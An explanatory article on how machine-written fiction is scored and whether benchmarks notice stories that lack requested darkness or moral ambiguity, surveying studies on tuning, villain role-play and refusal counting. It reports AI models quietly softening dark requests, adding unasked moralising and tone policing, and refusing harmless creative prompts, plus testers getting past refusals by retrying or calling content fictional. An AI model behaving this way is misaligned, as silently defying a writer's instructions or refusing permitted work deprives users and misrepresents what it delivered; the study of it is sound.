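# How machine-written fiction is judged, and whether the tests notice missing darkness, risk and moral ambiguity

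## What the tests measure and what counts as darkness, risk and moral ambiguity

Machine-written fiction is fiction that a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text, produces in response to a written request, or prompt. Researchers and companies compare models by scoring these stories, most of them short, in four main ways: expert writers fill in a checklist, readers choose between two texts, another LLM grades the text against a list of criteria, or a model trained on readers' past choices predicts what readers would like. A story can do well on all four and still avoid everything cruel, offensive or morally doubtful in its subject. Whether it loses marks for this depends on how each score works.

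Suppose a writer asks for a story about a man who betrays his brother and gets away with it. The model returns 1,200 words in which the man sells his brother's half of the family farm, prospers, sleeps badly, and finally drives out to confess, and his brother forgives him. The prose is fluent and the details are concrete, such as a barn that smells of diesel and wet hay, but the story doesn't have the ending the writer asked for. Which of a test's scores would be lower because of that?

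Perhaps none of the tests would catch the story's missed instruction. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) presents the Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW), an expert checklist of 14 yes/no questions. One is whether the ending feels "natural and earned", and several pages of insomnia prepare the confession rather well. A judge looking for sensory detail will find it in the hay. Only a judge who compares the story with the request has a clear reason to mark it down, and even that judge may decide that one missed instruction matters little when the writing is so competent.

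### Four ways of scoring a story

An expert judge is someone with training or professional standing in creative writing, such as a writing teacher, an editor, a literary agent or someone with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree. With an expert checklist, several experts read each story and answer the same fixed questions, and the score is the number of questions the story passes. An expert who finds the brother's confession cowardly can say so in a comment, but comments don't affect the score.

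In a pairwise comparison, a reader sees two texts, often two answers to the same prompt, and picks the better one. The texts are not scored individually, and the result is the share of comparisons each model wins. Readers may choose on any grounds, so a reader who wanted an unpunished betrayal can vote for one if either story contains it. If the betrayer confesses in both stories, one of them still wins. A quality missing from every story in a comparison is a shared absence, and it cannot affect which story wins.

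An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare texts, usually with a rubric, a fixed list of criteria that the judge scores one by one. The public leaderboard EQ-Bench uses such a judge to rank models' creative writing. *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents one rubric, the Psychological Depth Scale, condensed from 143 candidate criteria in 95 articles and books. Both student readers and LLMs have used it to score stories from 1 to 5 on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotion provocation and narrative complexity. None of these is directly about darkness or moral ambiguity. Emotion provocation covers strong feelings, whether positive or negative, so a tearful reconciliation can score as high as an unpunished betrayal. Narrative complexity covers intricate plots and developed characters, which a story can have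 while leaving no doubt about who was in the right. Authenticity comes closest, since one judge might find a character's guilty confession false, but another might find it true to life because guilt is common.

A reward model predicts which text people prefer. Its developers collect many of people's choices between pairs of texts and adjust the model until it scores the preferred text in each pair higher. It can then score any story without a human reader, and developers often use the scores to train other models, which then write more of whatever scored well. Gaps in the original pairs affect these scores. If no pair compared a story where a betrayal goes unpunished with one where the betrayer repents, the reward model has no direct evidence of which people prefer, and it will rank the two endings by whatever other features it has learned to associate with preferred texts.

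### Agreement between judges

Expert judging of stories goes back to the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) defines a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers, meaning people familiar with that kind of product, independently agree that it is. The judges work alone, without criteria or training. The researcher shows each of them the products in a different random order and tells them to rate the products against one another rather than against the great works of the field. The judges may not know why a piece strikes them as creative, but *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* (Jeffries, 2012) explains that their agreement is enough.

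So agreement carries all the weight. Amabile originally computed it from the number of judges, *n*, and the average correlation between pairs of judges, *r*:

reliability = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If ten judges' ratings correlate at only 0.3, the panel's reliability is 3 / 3.7, or 0.81, which is above the 0.70 that Hennessey and colleagues treat as acceptable. A panel can therefore be reliable even when any two of its members disagree a good deal. Under this method, the average rating of a panel that passes the threshold is valid by definition.

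The choice of judges affects the ratings. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, gave 205 college students ten minutes each to write a story titled "2305" or "execution". Ten published writers and a separate group of students rated the stories. The two groups' average ratings were close, but the ratings correlated at just 0.71, which means that about half of the variation in one group's ratings was not shared with the other's. The study's standard for letting novices replace experts in scoring individual stories was about 0.90. The students also agreed with one another far less than the writers did. Hennessey and colleagues ask only that judges know the field at least as well as the people whose work they rate. Neither source establishes whether novices rate mild stories more generously than experts do, but a finding about one kind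 of reader can't be assumed to hold for the other.

The technique does not detect what every story in a set lacks, because its ratings are "necessarily comparative", as Kaufman and colleagues put it. If every betrayer in a set of twelve stories repents, a panel will still find a best and a worst story, perhaps with excellent agreement, but the ratings will not show that all twelve lack an unrepentant betrayer. A partial remedy is to place the same few standard items in each set, as researchers can do when they want to compare separate sets of products. One published story in which the betrayer prospers, added to the twelve, would give the judges something to measure the others by.

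Because judges are given no criteria, experts who prize moral difficulty can reward it even though no rubric mentions it. However, Hennessey and colleagues warn that judges may call a product creative merely because they like it or think it well made, and therefore want separate ratings of technical quality and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal. If a panel's judges all favored stories that include reconciliations, their ratings would agree and look very reliable. Checklists remove the judges' freedom to choose their own criteria. Kaufman and colleagues say that in choosing a prizewinner "one doesn't compute a creativity rating by following a checklist", yet the TTCW is presented as derived from the same technique, on the ground that experts proposed its questions and experts answer them.

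Where the answers are yes or no, researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how far judges' agreement exceeds chance, with 0 at chance level and 1 at full agreement. If two judges each decide that 50 of 100 stories have earned endings, random answers at those rates would match on about 50 stories. If the judges actually match on 70, they beat chance by 20 matches out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.4. The TTCW's experts averaged 0.41 on a version of kappa for more than two judges. By a common convention that is "moderate" agreement, though the cut-offs rest on opinion.

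Kappa can be low for rare qualities even when judges agree on most stories, and moral ambiguity may well be rare. Suppose the judges are asked whether each of 100 stories leaves the reader unsure who was right. Each says yes to only 5, and 2 of those are the same. They agree on 94 stories, but because nearly every answer is no, they would agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is only 0.37. That is lower than in the first example, where they agreed on 70. A researcher who dropped the question as unreliable would remove the only item that could have shown a lack of moral ambiguity.

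### Darkness, risk, moral ambiguity and blandness

Darkness means cruelty, loss, violence, despair or an unhappy outcome that the story treats seriously. In Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery", villagers draw lots and stone the neighbour who loses, and the story ends as the stones begin to hit her. A story is morally ambiguous when it leaves the reader to decide who is right or how to judge an act. Ernest Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants", which Chakrabarty and colleagues use as their example of subtext, is almost entirely a conversation in which a couple discuss an abortion without naming it, and the narrator takes no side. Darkness and moral ambiguity are different qualities, since few readers of "The Lottery" wonder whether the stoning was fair, and "Hills Like White Elephants" contains no violence.

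Risk is a choice of subject, form or viewpoint that could offend, confuse or fail. William Faulkner's novel *The Sound and the Fury* opens with a narrator who moves between decades without warning, and some readers give up there. The brother story is also risky if it is written as requested, because a reader may take a story in which treachery is rewarded as approval of treachery.

Blandness is competent prose that lacks darkness, risk and moral ambiguity where the story calls for them. Darkness is not a merit in itself. A P. G. Wodehouse comedy has none and doesn't need any. Gratuitous cruelty is a fault, and if the model had added a scene in which the man tortures his brother's dog, the story would have been darker and probably worse. A good test of fiction should therefore detect when a story lacks the darkness it needs, not simply give points for suffering.

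It is easier to judge what a story needs when the request spells it out. The request for the brother story says that the man "gets away with it", so anyone can check whether he does. If the writer had asked only for a story about two brothers and a farm, a gentle story would have followed the instructions. Whether the model had wrongly avoided darker material would then be a literary judgment, and good readers could disagree about it. Evidence from explicit requests is therefore firmer, but it covers only writers who spell out what they want.

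The repentant brother is also an example of softening, which means answering a request for dark fiction with a milder story and not saying so. One possible cause is a cautious policy, meaning training or rules that make a model refuse or tone down content treated as harmful. A habit of writing tidy endings would produce the same story, so the text alone doesn't identify the cause. Softening is harder to notice than refusal because the writer still gets a complete story, which the judges then assess with the rest.

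### What a test can leave out, and what it can reward

In test theory, a test that omits part of what it is meant to measure has a problem called construct underrepresentation. The construct is what the score is supposed to stand for, in this case the quality of a piece of fiction. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes this as one of two major threats to the validity of any score, including ratings of artistic products. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where something outside the construct affects the score. For example, a history test written in difficult prose lowers the scores of poor readers who know their history. Scores can also come out too high, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant easiness.

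In his view, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. A checklist presented as a measure of only pacing and sensory detail doesn't need to cover moral ambiguity. The omission becomes a problem when someone cites the checklist's total as evidence that a model writes good fiction.

To apply this to stories, take two versions of the brother story, equal in length and style and identical up to the last scene. In one the man confesses. In the other he sits down to dinner in the house that he bought with the money. An instrument can treat the pair in three ways:

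- It penalises the absence. The confession scores lower, as it should given the request.
- It is indifferent. The two versions score about the same, and the instrument underrepresents the construct.
- It rewards the absence. The confession scores higher, and a model can gain marks by sparing its characters. This corresponds to Messick's easiness.

The last label is open to the objection that warmth is part of good fiction, so a judge who prefers the confession is measuring quality. Messick concedes that what counts as irrelevant is contentious and depends on the arguments for including it. The objection is partly persuasive for fiction in general, but much less so for this pair, because the writer said how the story should end.

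The three findings also need different evidence. Reading a rubric can establish that it has no item on moral ambiguity, but not that moral ambiguity has no effect on the scores. A judge's fondness for happy endings, or weariness of them, may still raise or lower the mark for engagement. To show indifference, a researcher needs scores for comparable stories, and enough of them that a real difference would have appeared, because a noisy test on a handful of stories will show no clear difference even if one exists. The stronger claim, that a test rewards the absence of moral ambiguity, requires a mild story to score higher than a darker one that matches it in everything else. High scores for mild stories aren't enough, since those stories may simply be better written.

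## What cautious models leave out of their stories

A test's failure to measure darkness and moral ambiguity matters mainly if machine-written stories have less of them than human ones. Several research groups have compared the two since 2024, and most found the machine-written stories happier, tidier or more likely to teach a lesson. There is much less evidence about why. Caution is one possible cause, but models might also write mild stories because people tend to prefer them or because the prompts invite them.

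### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, counted happy and unhappy endings. They collected Wikipedia's plot summaries of 819 recent films, leaving out famous ones that GPT-4 might have memorised. They gave GPT-4 each film's genre, a reworded title and the opening situation, and had it write its own summary. Three annotators labelled each of 440 of the summaries with one of seven story arcs, which describe how a protagonist's fortunes change over a plot. The sixteen annotators all had a background in English or story analysis, and their agreement was decent, with a kappa of 0.62.

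| Story arc | Human summaries | GPT-4 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Riches to Rags (a steady fall) | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus (fall, rise, fall) | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Rags to Riches (a steady rise) | 4.4% | 13.0% |

If the 440 summaries were split evenly between human writers and GPT-4, about 32 of the human stories showed steady decline, compared with 3 of GPT-4's. More than half of GPT-4's plots had the shape called Man in a Hole, where someone gets into trouble and gets out again. GPT-4 also placed the major setback and the climax earlier than human writers did, which left less of the story for things to go badly.

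This is history by now. It covers one model from 2023, writing 700-word film summaries, and nobody had asked it for a sad one.

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) studied much newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The researchers took 10,272 published short stories, had an LLM infer a writing prompt from each, and gave every prompt to all five models. The resulting stories were each about 5,000 words long. Gemini 3 Flash then answered the same 304 questions about every human and machine story. On a sample of 240 answers, it agreed closely with human readers (kappa 0.84).

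Morally ambivalent protagonists were less common in the machine stories but still appeared in 38% of them, against 59% of the human ones. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of the machine stories and 52% of the human ones, and machine plots more often ended in inner understanding or acceptance (47% against 27%). Refusals can't explain the gap in moral ambiguity, because the models declined to write only 24 of more than 51,000 stories.

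Gemini's stories had the bleakest settings, with 88% tagged as bleak and oppressive, but they also had the tidiest endings. In the brother story, for example, the farm could be much grimmer and the man would still drive out to confess. GPT-5.4 tended to leave reconciliations ambiguous, while events escalated least in Claude's stories.

Other, narrower comparisons suggest the same. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites a study by Rettberg and Wigers, who had one model write 11,800 stories from one prompt. In the great majority, someone in a small town settles a minor conflict with the help of local tradition and community events. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) looked at a set of science-fiction stories and found that characters got on significantly better with one another in the stories written by an LLM.

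Published stories have been through an editor, so the *StoryScope* figures may reflect a difference between professional and ordinary writing rather than between people and machines. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead compared 200 amateur stories from Reddit with 4,400 stories by eight older and mostly small models. An LLM classified each protagonist on eight either-or scales. The typical human and machine protagonists differed only on closure. Most of the human stories left the protagonist's fate or choices unresolved, while most of the machine stories settled them.

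A reader can be sure that a man did wrong without knowing what becomes of him, so an unresolved fate isn't the same as moral ambiguity. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to editors.

### Playing the villain

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can convincingly portray villains, such as an unrepentant betrayer. Its benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has a model play a character from existing fiction, given a profile and a scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The test set has 200 characters at each level, drawn from 325 scenes.

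LLMs also did the scoring, and Yi and colleagues don't name them. These raters looked for moments where the model's version of a character contradicted the profile, and gave each lapse 1 to 5 penalty points. The score is

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the penalty points, *D*ₘ the largest single penalty and *T* the number of turns the character speaks. A character with one lapse of the worst kind in ten turns gets 5 − 2.5 − 0.5 + 1.5, or 3.5.

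Across all models, the average was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop comes between the flawed but good characters and the egoists. The models seem to start having trouble when a character is selfish, and outright malice adds little difficulty. The man who sells his brother's half of the farm would probably count as an egoist.

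Among villains, the traits with the highest average penalties were hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52). Yi and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training interferes, because it teaches honesty and helpfulness. But their figures for common traits fit this explanation badly, since loyal paragons drew a higher average penalty (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33). Characters also usually have several traits, so a high penalty for deceitful characters doesn't establish that the deceit was what the models portrayed badly.

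A model can also score low on villains by making them hostile but not cunning, so a low score isn't a measure of niceness. In one scene, two scheming immortals try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and physical threats, and lost points for making them too openly aggressive. GLM-4.6, which scored highest at playing villains, kept the menace implicit. A judge who checked only for hostility would have missed the lack of cunning in Claude's version.

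### What writers have reported

Writers were complaining about these tools before most of the measurements existed. For *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), 13 professional writers wrote stories with Wordcraft, a Google text editor with a built-in language model. A central difficulty was that the model struggled to keep a writer's style and voice. This is relevant to risk, because a distinctive voice is often the risky part of a story, but it is only indirect evidence about dark subjects.

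*Fabula* (2026) summarises the concerns of emerging writers in a 2023 co-writing study by Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues as clichés, a lack of nuance and subtext, and "overly moralistic and predictable endings".

*Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (Li, Qu and Chang, 2026) uses the term "tone policing" for attempts to soften intense language or discourage a negative tone. Its evidence comes from chats the three researchers held themselves, though it is sometimes taken for writers' testimony. They ran 24 chats with one Gemini model, one for each combination of four literary forms and six subjects. Three subjects were sensitive (a serial killer, a narcissist, a virus) and three were harmless (such as making breakfast). At set points the researchers typed a line meant to provoke each bad habit they were studying, and afterwards all three judged whether it had appeared.

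By majority vote, tone policing appeared in 5 of the 24 chats and unrequested moralising in 6. The line meant to provoke tone policing asked for a character's dialogue in slang, so it tested reactions to informality more than to cruelty or despair. The moralising test is more relevant because the researchers wanted a hero to realise that only a lie could save the day. Moralising appeared in 5 of the 12 chats on harmless subjects and 1 of the 12 on sensitive ones, whereas a cautious policy should produce the opposite pattern. Li, Qu and Chang suggest that the model gives shorter answers on sensitive subjects and so has less room to moralise. That is possible, but with only 12 chats per group, the difference may not hold in a larger study.

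### What the developers say they want

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules don't require gentle stories. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, barred erotica, extreme gore and depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, except in creative and other contexts where such material is appropriate. It allowed no exception for sexual content involving minors. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, lists refusing to engage with fiction and lecturing people who haven't asked for it among the failures of over-caution. It also instructs Claude to weigh the value of creative work against the chance that somebody is using a story to extract dangerous information.

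Both companies revise these documents, but nothing in the wording above requires a model to make the treacherous brother repent against the writer's wishes. The policies describe what the companies intend, and training can also instil habits that nobody wrote down.

### Where the mildness comes from

An LLM starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then tune it in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) it learns from example answers, and in preference tuning it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Some models are then trained on tasks with checkable answers. Developers usually mix safety examples in with the other tuning data, so the effect of the safety examples is hard to isolate.

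If base models already wrote mild stories, their training text would be the likely cause. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Narrative Flattening* using OLMo 32B, whose developers released a copy from each training stage. They cut off 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* at four points, had each copy continue them, and used a classifier to assign an emotion to every sentence.

| Share of sentences | Base model | Human original | After the last tuning stage |
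|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | about 47% | about 20% | about 7.5% |
| Surprise and curiosity | about 33% | about 21% | about 13% |
| Neutral | about 13% | about 29% | about 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, and the fully tuned model wrote well under half as much as they did, so pretraining can't explain the shortage in this model. Sadness and loss stayed fairly stable after supervised fine-tuning, so tuning didn't remove every dark feeling. Because the classifier processes each sentence separately, its results can't show whether a betrayal goes unpunished.

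Li and colleagues argue that tuning does more than cut melodrama as a good editor would, because *The New Yorker* has good editors and its stories contain far more conflict than the tuned model's. This argument works for OLMo but less well for the three other model families they checked, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. In those three, the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 55–68% in the base models to 33–39% in the tuned ones, compared with 41% for the human writers. The share fell in all four families, but only OLMo ended up drastically below the human figure.

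The base model received only the opening of a story, while the tuned versions also received an instruction to continue it. The first step, from base model to SFT, therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt.

Prompts may also have affected the results of the other studies. *StoryScope* and *CASPER* both used an LLM to turn human stories into writing prompts, and if it left out the nastier parts of a premise, the models were never prompted to write them. Instructions can also make a story lighter or darker. *Narrative Landscape* (2026) tested GPT-5 both as a hopeful writer who leaves readers uplifted and as a cynical one who exposes futility and moral compromise. Any product with the first kind of instruction hidden in its settings would give its users mild stories, however the model was trained. Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4's plots became more varied when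 the prompt made it consider story arcs, which suggests that at least some of the sameness was a default rather than an inability.

Those defaults can be narrow. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four recent models, using prompts no more specific than "Write a story". Just over half the stories contained a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker". These words are rare in published novels and in the pretraining data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models with open training data. They are also uncommon in its tuning data, where only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contain any of them. Many of the other stories in the tuning data are fan fiction, crude comedy or adult material.

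OLMo didn't simply copy what it saw most. The share of stories with the stock words rises through the stages, from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the final stage. Hamilton and Mimno wonder whether tuning draws models towards the samples that are safest for work, but they leave that for others to test. Their breakdown by source gives the idea weak support, since the highest share, 22.8%, is in stories from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety data. However, that is about 23 stories, and a much larger instruction-following dataset comes close, with 20.4%.

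General preference tuning is a better-supported explanation than safety rules. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) describes a small poetry contest on four everyday subjects, including coffee and the weather. Human judges found the base model's poems the most original and the tuned models' poems the most pleasant, and pleasantness predicted which poems people preferred better than originality did. Training on such preferences can make a model's writing more pleasant even when no safety rule applies, as with a poem about coffee.

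The OLMo results fit that account in part. Human stories alternate between dwelling on a subject and jumping abruptly to another, and Li and colleagues measured how uneven those jumps were. The base model's continuations were 8% less uneven than the human ones. The gap grew to 15% after SFT and 22% after preference tuning, and the last stage didn't widen it further. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports that tuned models are also further than base models from professional writers in how uncertain their next words are. These comparisons are evidence that tuning changes the writing, but they don't identify which part of tuning is responsible. Li and colleagues list several possible causes, including annotators who reward conventional prose and example answers that read like office work, but not safety training.

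The claim that safety training causes these omissions rests on inference. Tian and colleagues mention tuning on human feedback as "one possible explanation" for the happy endings but don't test it. Li, Qu and Chang call the habits they observed frequent by-products of safety training, on the basis of one tuned model. Yi and colleagues make the most serious attempt to support the claim. They point out that the Claude models, which have a reputation for strict safety training, ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 at playing villains, although they were at or near the top of a general leaderboard where users vote for the better answer. But the two models that ranked lowest at playing villains were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-max, which have no such reputation. The study also included no base models and didn't measure how much safety training each model received.

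A simple experiment could isolate the effect of safety training. Researchers would tune two copies of one base model on the same data, but remove the safety examples for one copy, then ask both for the story of the man who betrays his brother and gets away with it. If both copies had him confess, safety training would not be the main cause. None of these studies ran that experiment, so for now "cautious" is a better description of the stories than an explanation of why they turn out that way.

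## Which prompts are tested and how refusals are counted

A test can exclude dark fiction before any judge reads a story. If no prompt calls for cruelty or an unhappy ending, a cautious model never has to write either. If the model refuses prompts that do, its score depends on how the testers count those refusals.

### Prompts that call for darkness

EQ-Bench ranks models on 32 writing prompts. LLM Stats' summary of the benchmark, *Creative Writing v3*, says the prompts test abilities including humour, romance, spatial awareness and unusual perspectives. EQ-Bench's *Sample Outputs* shows three of the prompts with one model's stories. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts for testing automated judges. The paper prints eight sample prompts, including one for a short story. The table sorts that prompt and the three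 from EQ-Bench.

| Prompt | What the story must contain | Would a mild story do? |
|---|---|---|
| The Azra Gambit | An armed escort takes a Mars settler to a stranger, who makes him an offer | Yes, with some menace |
| Darkroom Revelations | An art student is drawn to a classmate who is questioning his gender | Yes |
| Stolen Moments in Roma | A courier with a habit of stealing shows a shy academic around Rome | Yes |
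| Neighbours in a city | A noise upstairs leads to a quarrel, a poignant discovery and "eventual reconciliation" | Yes, and a bleak ending would break the instructions |

A writer could turn any of the first three prompts into a bleak story. The Mars colony runs on indentured labour, and the courier's thefts could ruin somebody. But a model can keep everything light without breaking any instruction. EQ-Bench's rubric has an item for "well-earned lightness or darkness", which a light story can satisfy on prompts like these.

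The neighbours prompt goes further by requiring the mild ending. Before any human scoring, Ying and colleagues ran an automated screen that removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt. This screen might have removed a story in which the neighbours stay enemies.

The benchmark's 15 fiction genres include suspense, military fiction and martial-arts fiction, which can all be dark, but they don't include horror, crime or tragedy. The bleakest of the eight samples is filed under "Funny". It is a piece of fan fiction about whether absolute loneliness is more terrifying than losing oneself in others.

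Some tests use everyday requests instead. Surge AI built its Hemingway-bench partly from prompts by parents who want bedtime stories and tenants writing to their landlords. These prompts are reasonable if the aim is to measure what most people use models for, and a bedtime story should be gentle. *The LLM Creativity benchmark*, last updated in May 2024, by contrast aimed to find models suited to "uncensored" creative work. A model's rank on a test of everyday requests is poor evidence of how it would do on a test of uncensored writing.

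### What filters and summaries remove

Researchers who don't write their own prompts often take them from records of real conversations that someone may already have filtered. For example, Kireyev (2026) notes in *RAW* that the public version of WildChat, a large collection of people's chats with LLMs, leaves out content flagged by moderation software, while a restricted version keeps it. Researchers choosing story requests from the public version would find few of the violent ones, even if they never meant to exclude them.

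Ying and colleagues describe no filter for adult or violent content. Two writing teachers drafted outlines of two or three sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full prompts, and the teachers checked the results, so how dark the prompts are depends on the teachers' taste and on what Gemini kept. The abstract of LitBench, a benchmark that Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) assembled from pairs of Reddit stories, mentions no content filter either, but abstracts rarely include that kind of detail.

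*HoWToBench* (2026) ends its scoring guidelines with a safety step that gives 1 point outright to "violent, bloody, horrifying, obscene, or abusive content", on a fiction scale of 1 to 10. Applied literally, this rule would give "The Lottery" the lowest possible mark. It would penalize darkness, not just leave it unmeasured. The wording alone doesn't show how strictly the judges follow the rule.

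A plot summary used as a prompt can also leave out a story's darkness or ambiguity. The stories behind the TTCW checklist came from one-sentence plots of *New Yorker* stories. "Hills Like White Elephants," for example, could become "A couple waiting for a train talk about an operation." A model could follow that prompt exactly and still have the two make up on the platform and board the train holding hands. A more explicit summary, such as "A man pressures his girlfriend to have an abortion," would remove the ambiguity about who is in the wrong.

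"The Lottery" loses less when summarized in a sentence. "A village holds a lottery and stones the loser" keeps the killing, although it spoils the surprise. Moral ambiguity is harder to summarize than violence because it usually comes from what the narrator leaves unsaid.

### The arithmetic of refusals

Suppose 20 of a test's 100 prompts are dark. A model refuses all 20, and its stories for the other 80 average 80 points. The testers will report an average of 80 if they drop the refusals, or 64 if they count each refusal as zero.

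A softened story counts toward the average like any other. Suppose two more models also average 80 on the ordinary prompts. One softens the 20 dark stories and gets 70 for each, because the judge marks them down for what is missing. The other writes what the prompts ask for and gets 75 for each, because such stories are hard to write well.

| What the model does with the 20 dark prompts | Average if refusals are dropped | Average if refusals count as zero |
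|---|---|---|
| Refuses them | 80 | 64 |
| Softens them (70 each) | 78 | 78 |
| Writes them as requested (75 each) | 79 | 79 |

When the testers drop refusals, the model that skipped the hardest part of the test gets the best score. Counting refusals as zero puts that model last, but the model that softened its stories still scores only one point below the one that followed the prompts. If the judge never checked the stories against the prompts, the softened ones might get 80 and come out ahead. HoWToBench's safety rule would put the model that followed the prompts at an even greater disadvantage. Its 20 dark stories would each get 1 out of 10, equivalent to 10 points, and its average would fall to 66.

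How refusals are counted matters only if models refuse fairly often. In the *StoryScope* study, they refused so rarely that scoring each refusal as zero would lower an average score of 80 by less than 0.04. A test may record no refusals because it has few dark prompts, which also leaves it unable to detect whether models soften dark material.

### What the documentation says about refusals

Ying and colleagues don't mention refusals. Their screen for prompt violations would presumably have caught any. Removing refusals doesn't inflate any model's score for fiction, because WritingPreferenceBench tests judges rather than writers. But if the screen removed every refusal, the pairs can't be used to test whether a judge would prefer a polite refusal to a disturbing story.

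*The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports refusals in much more detail. OpenAI's image model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts because its safety filter classed them as "violative cyber content", and several further attempts failed. The testers got past other refusals by trying again or by adding that the content was fictitious.

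Retrying a refused prompt changes what the score measures. Kireyev's chat records contain many near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, five independent attempts will produce at least one story about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). The benchmark would then almost always record a story, even though an ordinary user who asked once would have an even chance of being refused.

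Judges, whether models or people, can also refuse to rate a result. In the GenAI4IDN tests, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 declined to rate two results, and the testers kept the ratings from its predecessor. For *LLM Review* (2026), nine students rated machine-written science fiction after a warning about sensitive themes, and they could skip a story without penalty. If raters skip the darkest stories, only the readers least bothered by those stories will score them.

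Testers also need a way to recognise a refusal, and methods from other fields don't work well for fiction. The bias study *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) set aside any response that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or that was shorter than 50 characters. When a match came later in a response, the researchers checked it by hand. That check would be essential for fiction, since a character may well say "I can't forgive you." *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had an LLM classify each response twice and counted it as a refusal if either answer was yes. Both methods look for signs that the model hasn't done the task, so neither would be likely to detect a softened story, which is the right length and contains no apology.

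### How users and LLM judges rate refusals

If testers include refusals in the results, the outcome depends on who is judging. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared users with LLM judges on Chatbot Arena. On this website, people enter any prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The study covers general chat prompts and doesn't separate fiction from the rest.

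Pasch used 49,938 pairs of answers from one-turn conversations. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers sorted the answers in these pairs into types, including ethical and technical refusals, with 88% accuracy. An ethical refusal cites harm, law or propriety, while a technical refusal cites a limitation, such as no access to live data. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs that users had voted on.

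| Share of comparisons won | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Ethical refusals | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical refusals | 16% | 27% | 24% |

Ethical refusals won almost four times as often with the LLM judges as with users, partly because users declared far more ties. GPT-4o's tie rate was 22 percentage points lower than the users' for both ordinary answers and ethical refusals. For ordinary answers, the difference was split about equally between wins and losses, but for ethical refusals it all went to wins. Refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o (50%) as with users (51%). The LLM judges were therefore more lenient toward ethical refusals than users were, but by less than the raw win rates suggest.

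Pasch's regressions show the same pattern after adjusting for the answer's length, its similarity to the prompt and the type of answer it competed against. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 23 when Llama judged and 12 when GPT-4o judged. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. The model judges were therefore more lenient than users only towards ethical refusals.

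Pasch calls this a "moderation bias" and suspects that safety training makes models treat such refusals as good behaviour, but the study doesn't test the cause. Both judges are now old models. The results mean that refusing lowers a model's score less when an LLM does the judging, not that refusing raises it. Even with GPT-4o as the judge, ethical refusals lost more often than they won.

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), a companion study of the same votes, found that ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 15–17% of the time when the tool flagged a prompt as hateful or illicit, but only 5% when it flagged a prompt for violence, slightly less than the 7% for unflagged prompts. Requests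 for stories among the violent prompts could explain that low rate, but Pasch didn't check for them.

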